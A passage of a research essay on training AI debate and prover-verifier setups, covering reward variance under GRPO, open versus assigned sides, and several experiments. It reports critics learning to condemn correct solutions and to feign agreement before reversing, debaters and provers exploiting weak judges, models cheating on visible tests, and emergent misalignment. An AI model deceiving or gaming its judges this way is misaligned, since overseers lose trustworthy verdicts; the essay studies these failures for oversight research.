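Suppose true answers score 0.9 on average and false ones 0.3, and differences in how well the debater argues add a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. If the debater chooses the true answer 90% of the time, the variance is about 0.035, and 93% of it comes from the choice of answer. If the debater always chooses the true answer, the variance falls to 0.0025, all of it from the arguments. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which puts these small differences on the same scale as the earlier large ones. Training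 on the question therefore continues, but it improves only how the debater argues.

Whether that is good depends on why one argument scores a few hundredths higher than another. It may explain the answer more clearly, or it may use flattery or an appeal to authority. If the judge has learned to trust the debater, the scores will also be closer together.

Small differences in reward may also be due to chance. Suppose the reward is the average of eight votes, as in Google DeepMind's runs, and every attempt is equally good, with a 99% chance of winning each vote. In a group of eight attempts, at least one of the 64 votes will go against the debater about 47% of the time. If exactly one does, the attempt that lost it scores 0.875 and the others score 1. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had lost all eight votes.

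*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, proves that GRPO can, in the worst case, magnify a single vote in this way by a factor as large as the number of voters. Training on averaged votes broke down for one of its models, while another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were finely graded and noisy. Leaving it out seems a sensible precaution for debates with graded scores. It isn't clear whether the problem affected the DeepMind runs, which used a proprietary algorithm.

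An experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows that choosing and arguing are separate skills. They kept the model that wrote Alice's solutions fixed and trained only Bob, using the answer key. When they rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed. So a debater that can identify the right answer may still argue for it much less well than it could.

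It is harder for a debater to practice attacking false answers on a solved question, because someone has to supply a false answer. Two honest debaters in fully open debate never supply one, and in open debate a proposer that is always right gives the critic only true answers to attack. The proposer may get some practice at exposing falsehoods if the protocol lets it reply to the critic.

### Would assigned sides bring the signal back?

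Assigning sides guarantees a false argument in every debate, but it doesn't by itself increase the variation in reward that training learns from. Suppose the truth wins 95% of debates. The honest debater's reward then has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The dishonest debater wins the other 5%, so its reward has the same variance. In either role, all eight attempts receive the same reward in about 66% of groups of eight. A debater that chose the true side and won 95% of the time would have the same figures.

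When sides are assigned, putting honest and dishonest attempts in the same group raises the variance of the reward to 0.25, because each attempt has a 50% chance of winning overall. This can make assigned sides look better for training than they are, since 0.2025 of that variance comes from the coin toss that decides which side the model defends. The model can't influence the toss, so its effect on the updates cancels out on average and only adds noise. Comparing attempts only with others in the same role avoids this.

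More signal returns if the dishonest debater improves. When the truth wins 80% of the time, the variance in both roles is 0.16, and only 17% of groups have identical scores. The honest debater can then learn from its losses how to answer the better lies. At the start, about a third of the dishonest debater's groups contain at least one win, so it has some wins to learn from. That share is only about 8% if the truth wins 99% of the time, and if no lie ever works, the dishonest debater can't begin to improve.

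The critic in open debate can improve during training, just as an opponent can when sides are assigned. Because a steady win rate between current versions could hide improvement in both, Kenton and colleagues pitted each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice kept getting better against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob kept getting better against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After that, neither clearly improved. So an opponent can keep a debater learning for a while, but in this case it didn't do so indefinitely.

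More variance in the reward isn't always better, either. Variance peaks at 0.25 when the truth wins half the time, but a judge who produces that result can't tell truth from lies. Two honest copies in fully open debate also reach 0.25 if the judge must name a winner and each wins half the time, but they agree on the answer, so that variance can train only how they argue.

### A winning answer may be wrong

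So far, "solved" has meant that the debater is right and the judge agrees, but the algorithm receives only the judge's verdict. The table shows how little we can infer about accuracy from the variance when each attempt either wins or loses.

| The debater's answers | Share the judge accepts | Reward variance | Probability that eight attempts score alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0 | 100% |
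| Always right | 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Right half the time | 100% of right and wrong answers | 0 | 100% |
| Right half the time | 100% of right answers, no wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.8% |

A debater that is always right but loses 10% of the time still gets plenty of updates, which may help it explain its answer better or may only reflect the judge's mistakes. Learning which answer to choose depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the speed of learning is proportional to this difference. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.9. If it accepts 95% of both, the difference is zero, and the model learns nothing about which answer to choose, however often it is wrong.

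Under GRPO, a confidently wrong debater whose judge always agrees therefore learns nothing, just like one that is always right. Designers with an answer key can tell the two apart. Without one, a filter like dynamic sampling would discard both kinds of question because every attempt won. The debater might occasionally give the right answer, but that attempt would earn no more than the wrong ones. Training could favour the right answer only if something, such as a critic's objection, led the judge to start rejecting the wrong one.

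## What have experiments with freely chosen answers found?

Some researchers have measured whether a critic's objection makes a judge reject more wrong answers, using debaters that had already finished training. Others have trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. They assigned the sides at first, but in two experiments from 2026 the proposer chose its own answer. In many of the experiments where the proposer could choose, the critic could not.

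A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues introduced open debate. When the models defended the answer they would have given anyway, judges accepted wrong answers less often after a debate than after a consultancy. The study did not train models to debate, so it could not show what debaters would learn from the judges' decisions. It also did not test fully open debate.

The gains from debate were also smaller than in earlier studies where the judge couldn't read the text under discussion. Elasky and colleagues point out that some of the benefit in those studies probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge had never seen. On a programming or logic problem, the judge already has the full question and answer, so debate can help only by making the answer easier to check.

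### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case and let the critic choose as well. A proposer wrote a solution, and the critic decided whether to agree or disagree with it. Each then made two speeches and could not switch positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. In another, the judge saw only the solution.

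Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the judge's acceptances and one for its rejections. The acceptance score combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The rejection score does the same for rejected and wrong solutions. The original paper covered five pairings of debater and judge, and the researchers added three on mathematics in June 2026.

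| Debater and judge | Task | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
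| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Debate beat consultancy by about 0.14 to 0.16 on three of the original five pairings and made no reliable difference on the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code fell to 0.07. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

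Elasky and colleagues consider accepting wrong solutions the more valuable error to remove, because it rewards the model for them, while rejecting a right solution only withholds a reward. The distinction matters less for training methods that compare attempts at the same question. These methods depend only on the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions, and either error narrows that gap.

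The mathematics results raise the count to five pairings out of eight, but they need careful interpretation. The gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well as in debate when it saw only the solution. So debate's advantage came from the harm consultancy did, since the proposer's speeches made the judge too ready to agree. For the smaller Qwen pair, the judge did best with no speeches.

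A researcher who read the results objected to macro-F1 because it favours a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has a macro-F1 of 0.43 and one that tosses a coin has 0.47, although neither can tell a right solution from a wrong one. Elasky and Nakasako responded by calculating balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones, which is 50% for both of those judges. By this measure, debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 percentage points on the three original pairings where it had helped, and by about 6 on the two new ones.

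### When the judge should listen to the critic

Debate helped in the original experiments when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings without a gain, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic. The critic found checking easier than solving in every pairing, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could correctly classify solutions 76% to 91% of the time.

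The judge also has to check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked anything out for itself. On the pairings where debate helped, the judge did so in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it often just summarised the two sides. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so five pairings can't show which matters more.

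Even the judges that did check may have relied heavily on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is expected, because a critic tends to be wrong about harder problems. But the researchers suspect that the judge was mostly repeating the critic's opinion, despite instructions to verify both sides.

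If so, a critic that is free to agree helps only as long as its opinion is good. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 raised a related objection, that the setup resembled a grader with some assistance more than an adversarial debate. The researcher added that overseers need to know how a protocol holds up when the debaters try to win. Elasky and Nakasako accepted that their version was collaborative, and they plan to train debaters both this way and under zero-sum rewards.

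On code, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the benefit wasn't simply due to more computation. On the pairings where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, since adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Training could still make rebuttals useful by giving a proposer practice at defending a true answer or by making critics more careful.

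### Training against a critic that has to object

Two experiments in 2026 trained the proposer and critic together but did not train the judge. In both, the proposer chose its answer, and the critic was rewarded whenever the judge sided against that answer.

The smaller of the two experiments used MATH, a collection of competition math problems. A 30-billion-parameter model played both proposer and critic, and a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model judged whether the proposer's solution was correct. In the short version, the critic spoke once. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. The researchers compared both versions with open consultancy and with training on the true answers.

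With the weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose under every method. Debate ranked between consultancy and training on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. When they replaced the judge with a copy of the debaters' starting model, the four methods gave similar results, because that judge could already classify the solutions almost perfectly.

But after about 50 training steps of the longer debates, the weak judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully, whether or not it had found an error. In the longer debates, it sometimes appeared to agree at first and then reversed itself in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly.

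The proposer kept improving while the judge's verdicts deteriorated, which is possible because a judge can be useless as a source of verdicts and still be useful as a source of reward. For example, if 90% of solutions are right, a lenient judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones gives correct verdicts 85% of the time. A harsh judge that accepts 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones gives correct verdicts 45% of the time. With either judge, a right solution is 30 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to get the answer right.

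The researchers blamed the advantage of speaking last and the critic's incentives, since the critic earned nothing by being honest about a correct solution. They suggested penalising critics for objections that the proposer can show to be unfounded, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. They also warned against reading too much into the improvement in accuracy, because the main results came from a single run of each method and they had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

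### Harder problems and shorter critiques

The larger experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debater started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge during training.

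| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers, but this was a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak was higher than the peak without a critic at 99.9%, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and includes only one run on true answers.

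The results after accuracy peaked matter more, because designers who have no answer key can't see when the peak occurs and need a method that stays accurate if they train too long. Without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak as Alice learned to impress the judge, while with a critic it stayed near its highest level. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also held roughly steady for much longer when the judge heard from Bob, the critic.

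The judge did better here than in the experiment on MATH, partly because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A word limit is a crude restraint because it also stops critics from fully explaining subtle errors.

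An extra turn for rebuttal made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but it helped in those by Kenton and colleagues, though only with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, which made it easier to exploit with or without Bob. When Alice could answer Bob's critique before this judge, her accuracy on new problems was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

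### False objections become more common as the proposer improves

In open debate, the critic makes most of the false arguments, and has to make more of them as the proposer improves. Bob, the critic, faced a correct solution about two-thirds of the time when training started and about three-quarters at the peak.

The proposer's accuracy may help explain why the two training experiments turned out differently for the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the model in the other experiment could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why its researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic has a real error to point out in only one debate out of 20, and in the rest it can earn reward only by persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, there is a real error in one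 debate out of four, so the critic earns more reward by learning to find errors. But the two experiments also differed in their models, judges and word limits, so this is only one possible explanation.

The DeepMind runs include both sound and mistaken objections. In one debate, Alice looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a quantity in it could reach a certain bound. Bob pointed out that the equation she relied on has only one real solution at that bound instead of the required three, and the judge ruled against her. In another, Alice's solution was right, but Bob accused her of mishandling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

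The judge's instructions helped it by warning that Bob was "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct". The judge was frozen, so training couldn't teach it to follow the simpler rule of rejecting every critique instead.

False critiques didn't stop Alice from learning, either. In one test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so he had to defend her errors and attack her correct work. Bob kept making up flaws throughout training, and the judge often believed him. Alice still learned to solve the problems correctly, and her peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts.

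### Why the critics stopped conceding

Bob's early concessions are the closest these training runs came to letting both sides choose. One of his two prompts told him not to suggest that a solution was correct, even if he couldn't find a mistake, so a lack of concessions under that prompt is unsurprising. He also stopped conceding under the "Honest Broker" prompt, which is more informative.

This happens because of how Bob, the critic, is rewarded. Suppose the judge accepts a correct solution 98% of the time if Bob concedes and 90% of the time if he objects. He then earns 0.02 on average for conceding and 0.10 for objecting. Both rewards are low, but training reinforces objecting because it earns more. An instruction to be honest can affect how Bob behaves at the start of training, but it can't remove the difference in reward.

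The critic in the MATH experiment went further by appearing to agree with the solution before attacking it. A judge or designer shouldn't assume that a critic that agrees has judged the solution correct, unless the critic loses reward for agreeing with a wrong one, as it would under the rewards that Elasky and Nakasako proposed.

A simpler way to let debaters agree is to allow draws. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found that it did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They report this in a single sentence, without giving the rule for a draw or any figures, so it is weak evidence about draws in general.

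One plausible reason for the failure is that draws can shrink Alice's advantage from being right. If a draw gives each side 0.5 and Bob accepts one whenever he can't find an error, Alice gets 0.5 for a correct solution that would otherwise have earned her about 0.9. If a wrong solution still earns her 0.2, her advantage from being right falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and noise in the judge's votes can hide it more easily. Giving Alice more than Bob for a draw would avoid some of this, but Bob would again have less reason to accept it.

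### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of training one. It used best-of-N selection, which produces many responses and keeps the one that scores highest, as a substitute for reinforcement learning that takes less compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual logic, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then scored every combination.

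The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side selected more or less strongly. A critic that drew ten of the 50 critiques at random and used the best of them would use the most damaging critique about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it used one at random. They worked out how well each solution would survive the critic's selected critiques, and let the proposer favour the solutions that survived best. This treats the critic as an opponent trying to make the proposer lose, as in open debate.

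On the programming questions, when there was no critic, selecting the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but be right less often. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming and logic questions but lowered it on the formal proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than debate.

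Selecting stronger critiques, however, made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy, so an ordinary critic seemed to help as much as an optimised one. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive, because stronger selection also makes the estimates noisier and small benefits harder to detect. The questions may have been too easy for a better critic to help. The critic also had to write without hidden reasoning, and it often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

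Based on preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to train alongside Alice. When they trained her against a critic that didn't learn, she did no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. Like the result on draws, this was reported without figures.

Both findings could be right. Reinforcement learning can gradually make new tricks common, whereas best-of-N selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't discover a trick that works on all of them. Such tricks may be easy to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the gap between familiar and new problems grew a lot for a model trained on true answers but only a little for one trained on the judge's verdicts. They infer that skill at persuading a judge carries over to new problems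 more easily than skill at mathematics. A critic that never learns might be adequate for a few rounds of selection but easy to beat after thousands of training steps.

### Two free answers in front of one judge

Neither training experiment could test what happens when both debaters choose their answers, or when a trained judge stops checking, because the critics had to object and the judges were frozen. Alice's accuracy levelled off with about a quarter of the new problems still unsolved, so a lack of mistakes to learn from can't fully explain the plateau.

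There are two pieces of evidence on what happens when two models both choose an answer freely. The first comes from Elasky and Nakasako, who tried having two debaters each propose a solution before settling on a proposer and a critic. They dropped the idea early because, if the judge scores each debater only on the quality of its final answer, neither has a reason to engage with what the other wrote.

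Kenton and colleagues tried something similar without any arguing. They showed the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one the judge chose and 0 to the other. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The researchers had expected this setup to be harder to exploit, since a correct solution next to a wrong one should make the error easier to see.

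Alice's accuracy may explain why. If she is right 75% of the time, at most 37.5% of pairs contain one right and one wrong solution. In the other pairs, both are right or both are wrong, but the judge still has to prefer one. Its choice can't reward Alice for being right, and may reward whatever made one solution look better. Two debaters under the 2018 rules would face the same problem whenever they gave the same answer, although they could criticise each other's reasoning.

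## What does assigning the false side add, and what does it cost?

When sides are assigned, every debate includes an argument for a false answer. The judge can always choose a true answer instead, and a judge in training sees many false claims to learn from. But the model also spends half its practice arguing for things that aren't true.

### Debaters trained on assigned answers

In Radhakrishnan's experiments for *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the debater and the judge that trained alongside it both started from versions of the language model Claude 2. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so he asked only for opening statements. The debater wrote a case for each answer to a question about a story without seeing the opposing case. A program marked which quotations came from the story, and the judge was instructed to trust only those. For comparison,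 he also trained a "blind" judge that saw the question and the two answers but no arguments. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 questions that he kept out of training.

| Training step | Judge | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The judge's lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 to about 11 percentage points. Each figure is an average over weak and strong debaters, so the gain probably came from training the judge rather than from better arguments. Radhakrishnan hoped that stronger debaters would also make the judge more accurate, but he found no strong effect and suspected that the models weren't yet capable enough. The judge was less accurate when one debater was stronger than the other, though the drop was smaller after training.

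In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained only the debaters and kept the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo already tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debate studies. Without that tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were defending the right answer. The debaters were copies of a model with 8 billion parameters, and they argued about stories the judge couldn't read. At each turn in training, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side, estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side after each, and made the more persuasive speech more likely. Because both speeches defended the same answer, the random assignment of sides added no noise to the comparison.

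Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained against the same judge also became more persuasive, winning 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. Like the debaters, these consultants had defended a false answer half the time. So defending false answers that often wasn't enough for training to improve a frozen judge's accuracy, and the difference probably came from having an opponent.

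The opponent seems to have helped mainly by letting the judge compare two cases. Across all stages of training, the judge was 68% accurate with one consultant and 72% accurate when the researchers averaged its scores from separate consultancies for the two answers. It was 75% accurate when it read both consultants' cases together, and 77% accurate in debates. The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so replying to an opponent can explain only a small part of the gain. The judge was also about as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-turn debates.

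After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. But these results give little support to one hope for assigned sides, that an honest debater gets better at exposing lies by facing them.

### Rewarding a prover for convincing mistakes

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, assigned a model to write wrong solutions mainly to improve the model judging them. At OpenAI, they trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller model, the verifier, to score its solutions. A prompt randomly assigned the prover one of two roles. In both roles it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the "helpful" role and wrong in the "sneaky" role. In each round, they trained a new verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions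 from earlier provers, then trained a new prover against it.

To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, the researchers trained separate provers solely to attack them. These provers took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. The helpful prover also became more accurate, and people with 45 seconds to check each of its solutions judged them more accurately in later rounds.

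A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. This may limit how much a judge can learn from assigned lies when it is about as capable as the debater.

The helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only to be right, at about 60% compared with 80% in Kim and Lee (2026), *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kim and Lee therefore trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, then trained another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check. In its sneaky role, the translator had to argue for a wrong answer, so they gave it the correct answer to avoid.

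On new problems, the translator's answers were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's rerun of the original method. The prover in that rerun couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its lower accuracy. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so this verifier also seems to have learned from assigned falsehoods. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

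### How many false sides to assign

A designer could let the debater choose in most rounds and assign it the false side in the rest. Suppose a consultant chooses the true answer 95% of the time, and the designer wants a fifth of the cases to be false. If she assigns the false side in share x of the rounds, the false cases are those rounds plus 5% of the others, or x + 0.05(1 − x). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. In 10,000 rounds, the judge would read 1,579 false cases that the designer assigned and 421 that the consultant chose.

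The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures, with the same judge, whose only evidence is a clue that misleads it one time in six. The third column shows how much the judge's average logarithmic penalty falls when it learns to use the clue. The last column shows how much more reward the consultant earns on average for a true case than for a false one.

| False cases | Rounds assigned to the false side | Judge's gain from using the clue | Extra reward for the truth |
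|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 35% | 32% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Raising the share of false cases from 5% to 20% more than triples the judge's gain from reading the evidence. Going from 20% to 50% increases that gain by only half, but takes three times as many assigned lies. If there is reason to limit assigned lies, 20% looks like a sensible compromise. The judge should then train on probabilities, because accuracy alone would barely reward it for using the clue. Accepting every case would make it 80% accurate, and using the clue would raise that only to 83%.

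Assigning only false sides gives the judge a new shortcut. If assigned cases sound different from chosen ones, the judge can reject every case that sounds assigned without checking the arguments. A designer can prevent this by choosing the side by coin toss in a third of the rounds and leaving the choice free in the others. A fifth of the cases are still false, but a case that sounds assigned is now true half the time. Roger's recipe for training a judge uses a coin toss in every round. In fully open debate, assigning opposite sides in a third of the debates has the same effect on the base rate.

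### Do assigned lies resemble the ones a model would choose?

In the 20% mixture, the designer assigned about four out of five of the false cases. If the consultant chose correctly 99% of the time, the designer would have to assign 96% of them. What the judge learns would then depend almost entirely on how closely the assigned cases resemble the lies it needs to catch.

Helpful and sneaky solutions may differ in style. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell them apart. By the end of the first round it could do so almost perfectly, which suggests that the two roles had developed different ways of writing. A verifier could then score well by recognising the sneaky style, without learning to catch a wrong solution written in the helpful style. The difference in style had nearly disappeared by the last round. It persisted under another reward, which gave a fixed penalty to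 any solution whose correctness didn't match the prover's role. Under that reward, the verifiers didn't consistently become harder to fool.

Carro and colleagues found that, even without training, models argue differently for and against their own views. They showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for each side, without revealing which side the model believed. GPT-5 tended to find the argument against the model's own view clearer, more relevant and more aggressive towards the opponent. In consultancies, models had an advantage when defending their own view, whether they or the researchers had chosen the side. So, at least on questions of opinion, whether a model believes its side may matter more than who picks it, in which case assigned and chosen lies would have much in common.

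The closest to a direct comparison is another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, in which the prover had no assigned role. Its reward was the verifier's score, as in open consultancy. The researchers trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then trained the next verifier on equal numbers of its right and wrong solutions. The prover therefore produced many wrong solutions without being assigned to, once it had found the verifier's weaknesses.

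Later verifiers generally became harder to fool in the same way, but they improved only some of the time against attackers rewarded specifically for wrong solutions. Verifiers trained on assigned falsehoods became harder to fool for an attacker without an assigned role. In this experiment, training on assigned lies prepared verifiers for chosen lies more reliably than the other way around. The problems were easy and the solutions fairly standard, so training on lies about harder subjects might not carry over as well.

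A small test in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) also suggests that a judge can learn from falsehoods nobody assigned. An automated search repeatedly edited programs to raise the score a verifier gave them. When the verifier was frozen, the search found a way to inflate the score within about 15 steps, and the programs' true quality stayed at 0.178. When the researchers updated the verifier each round, true quality reached 0.297 and was still rising after 250 steps. However, the updated verifier ended up scoring these programs too low, so training a judge on an adversary's work can also make it underrate that work.

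Neither experiment had a debater that was almost always honest. Both relied on optimising against a verifier until its weaknesses showed. This produces many falsehoods, but a designer is unlikely to want to do it to a model she plans to deploy.

### Reasoning that could support the other answer

In *Open consultancy*, Roger uses a third toy model to argue that assigned sides can discourage useful reasoning. Suppose the only way to settle a mathematical statement is a long calculation whose result nobody can predict. An open consultant can write out the calculation and then defend whichever answer it supports. A debater with an assigned answer takes a risk by starting the calculation, because half the time it will support the opponent.

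For example, suppose a debater earns 0.95 for presenting a calculation that supports its answer, 0.05 for one that contradicts it, and 0.6 for a vague argument with no calculation. A debater with an assigned side earns 0.5 on average if it starts the calculation, so it does better with the vague argument. An open consultant can calculate first, then choose the answer the calculation supports and earn 0.95. Assigning sides would therefore train the model to avoid the calculation that could answer the question.

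The example depends on the judge seeing the reasoning as the debater writes it. A debater that can reason privately can finish the calculation and show it only if it helps. In a debate, the side with the true answer would then have a strong incentive to show the calculation. Roger expected open consultancy's advantage to be greatest when the model could not reason privately.

The researcher who replied to Roger pointed out that debaters can also reason before settling on an answer. They could sample several lines of reasoning and keep one that supports the assigned answer. Roger agreed that this often works for the true answer but thought it might work terribly for the false one. Honest reasoning rarely leads to a false answer, so the debater would usually have to invent a justification afterwards.

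His own compromise is to add an open consultant to an assigned debate. The judge reads the consultant's reasoning along with the debaters' arguments, some of which may be about that reasoning. He expected debaters to be less concerned with the truth in those arguments than in ordinary debate. If training mixed assigned rounds with other kinds, the problem would arise only in the assigned rounds, and the model could still learn to calculate first in the others.

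### What practice at lying might teach

When one model plays both sides, training rewards the same weights for honest arguments and for successful deception. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall towards the end of each round. They suggest that sharing weights with the sneaky prover may have hurt it. A critic who must always object gets similar practice at misleading the judge, so open debate partly shares this problem.

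Training a model to argue for falsehoods might also make dishonesty part of its character, which would affect its behaviour outside debates. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice.

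Mixing in good behaviour doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when a prompt asked it to format its answers like code, 22.3% of them were misaligned, compared with 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained with only 5% insecure code and, in another experiment, after 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

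By analogy, a debater that argues for the false side in 16% of rounds might seem honest in ordinary conversation but become dishonest when a prompt resembles a debate. That would be a problem if designers deployed it with prompts like those used in training. The analogy is loose, because insecure code can harm a user who trusts it, whereas a debater argues before a judge who expects some of the arguments to be false. The training also differs, since Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate examples, while debaters learn from rewards for their own attempts. When the researchers trained a model on text it had written itself, the problem tended to shrink but didn't disappear.

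### Telling the model that the lie is an assignment

One remedy is to make the role explicit, so that the model learns to deceive only when asked. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a model on programs that cheated to pass a visible test, using prompts that instructed it to write code that would work only on that test. When later given ordinary prompts, the model cheated less than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried, with little loss of the skills they wanted the model to learn.

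The wording of the instruction strongly affects how well it works. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the instruction much less effective. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the instruction has to describe the bad behaviour, and that a similar-looking prompt without that description gave no protection.

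An instruction to "defend answer B" may not be enough, because it doesn't say that B is false. A clearer instruction would say that B is false and ask the debater to make the best case for it anyway. Designers can write such an instruction only for questions with known answers, but those are also the questions on which they can train a judge.

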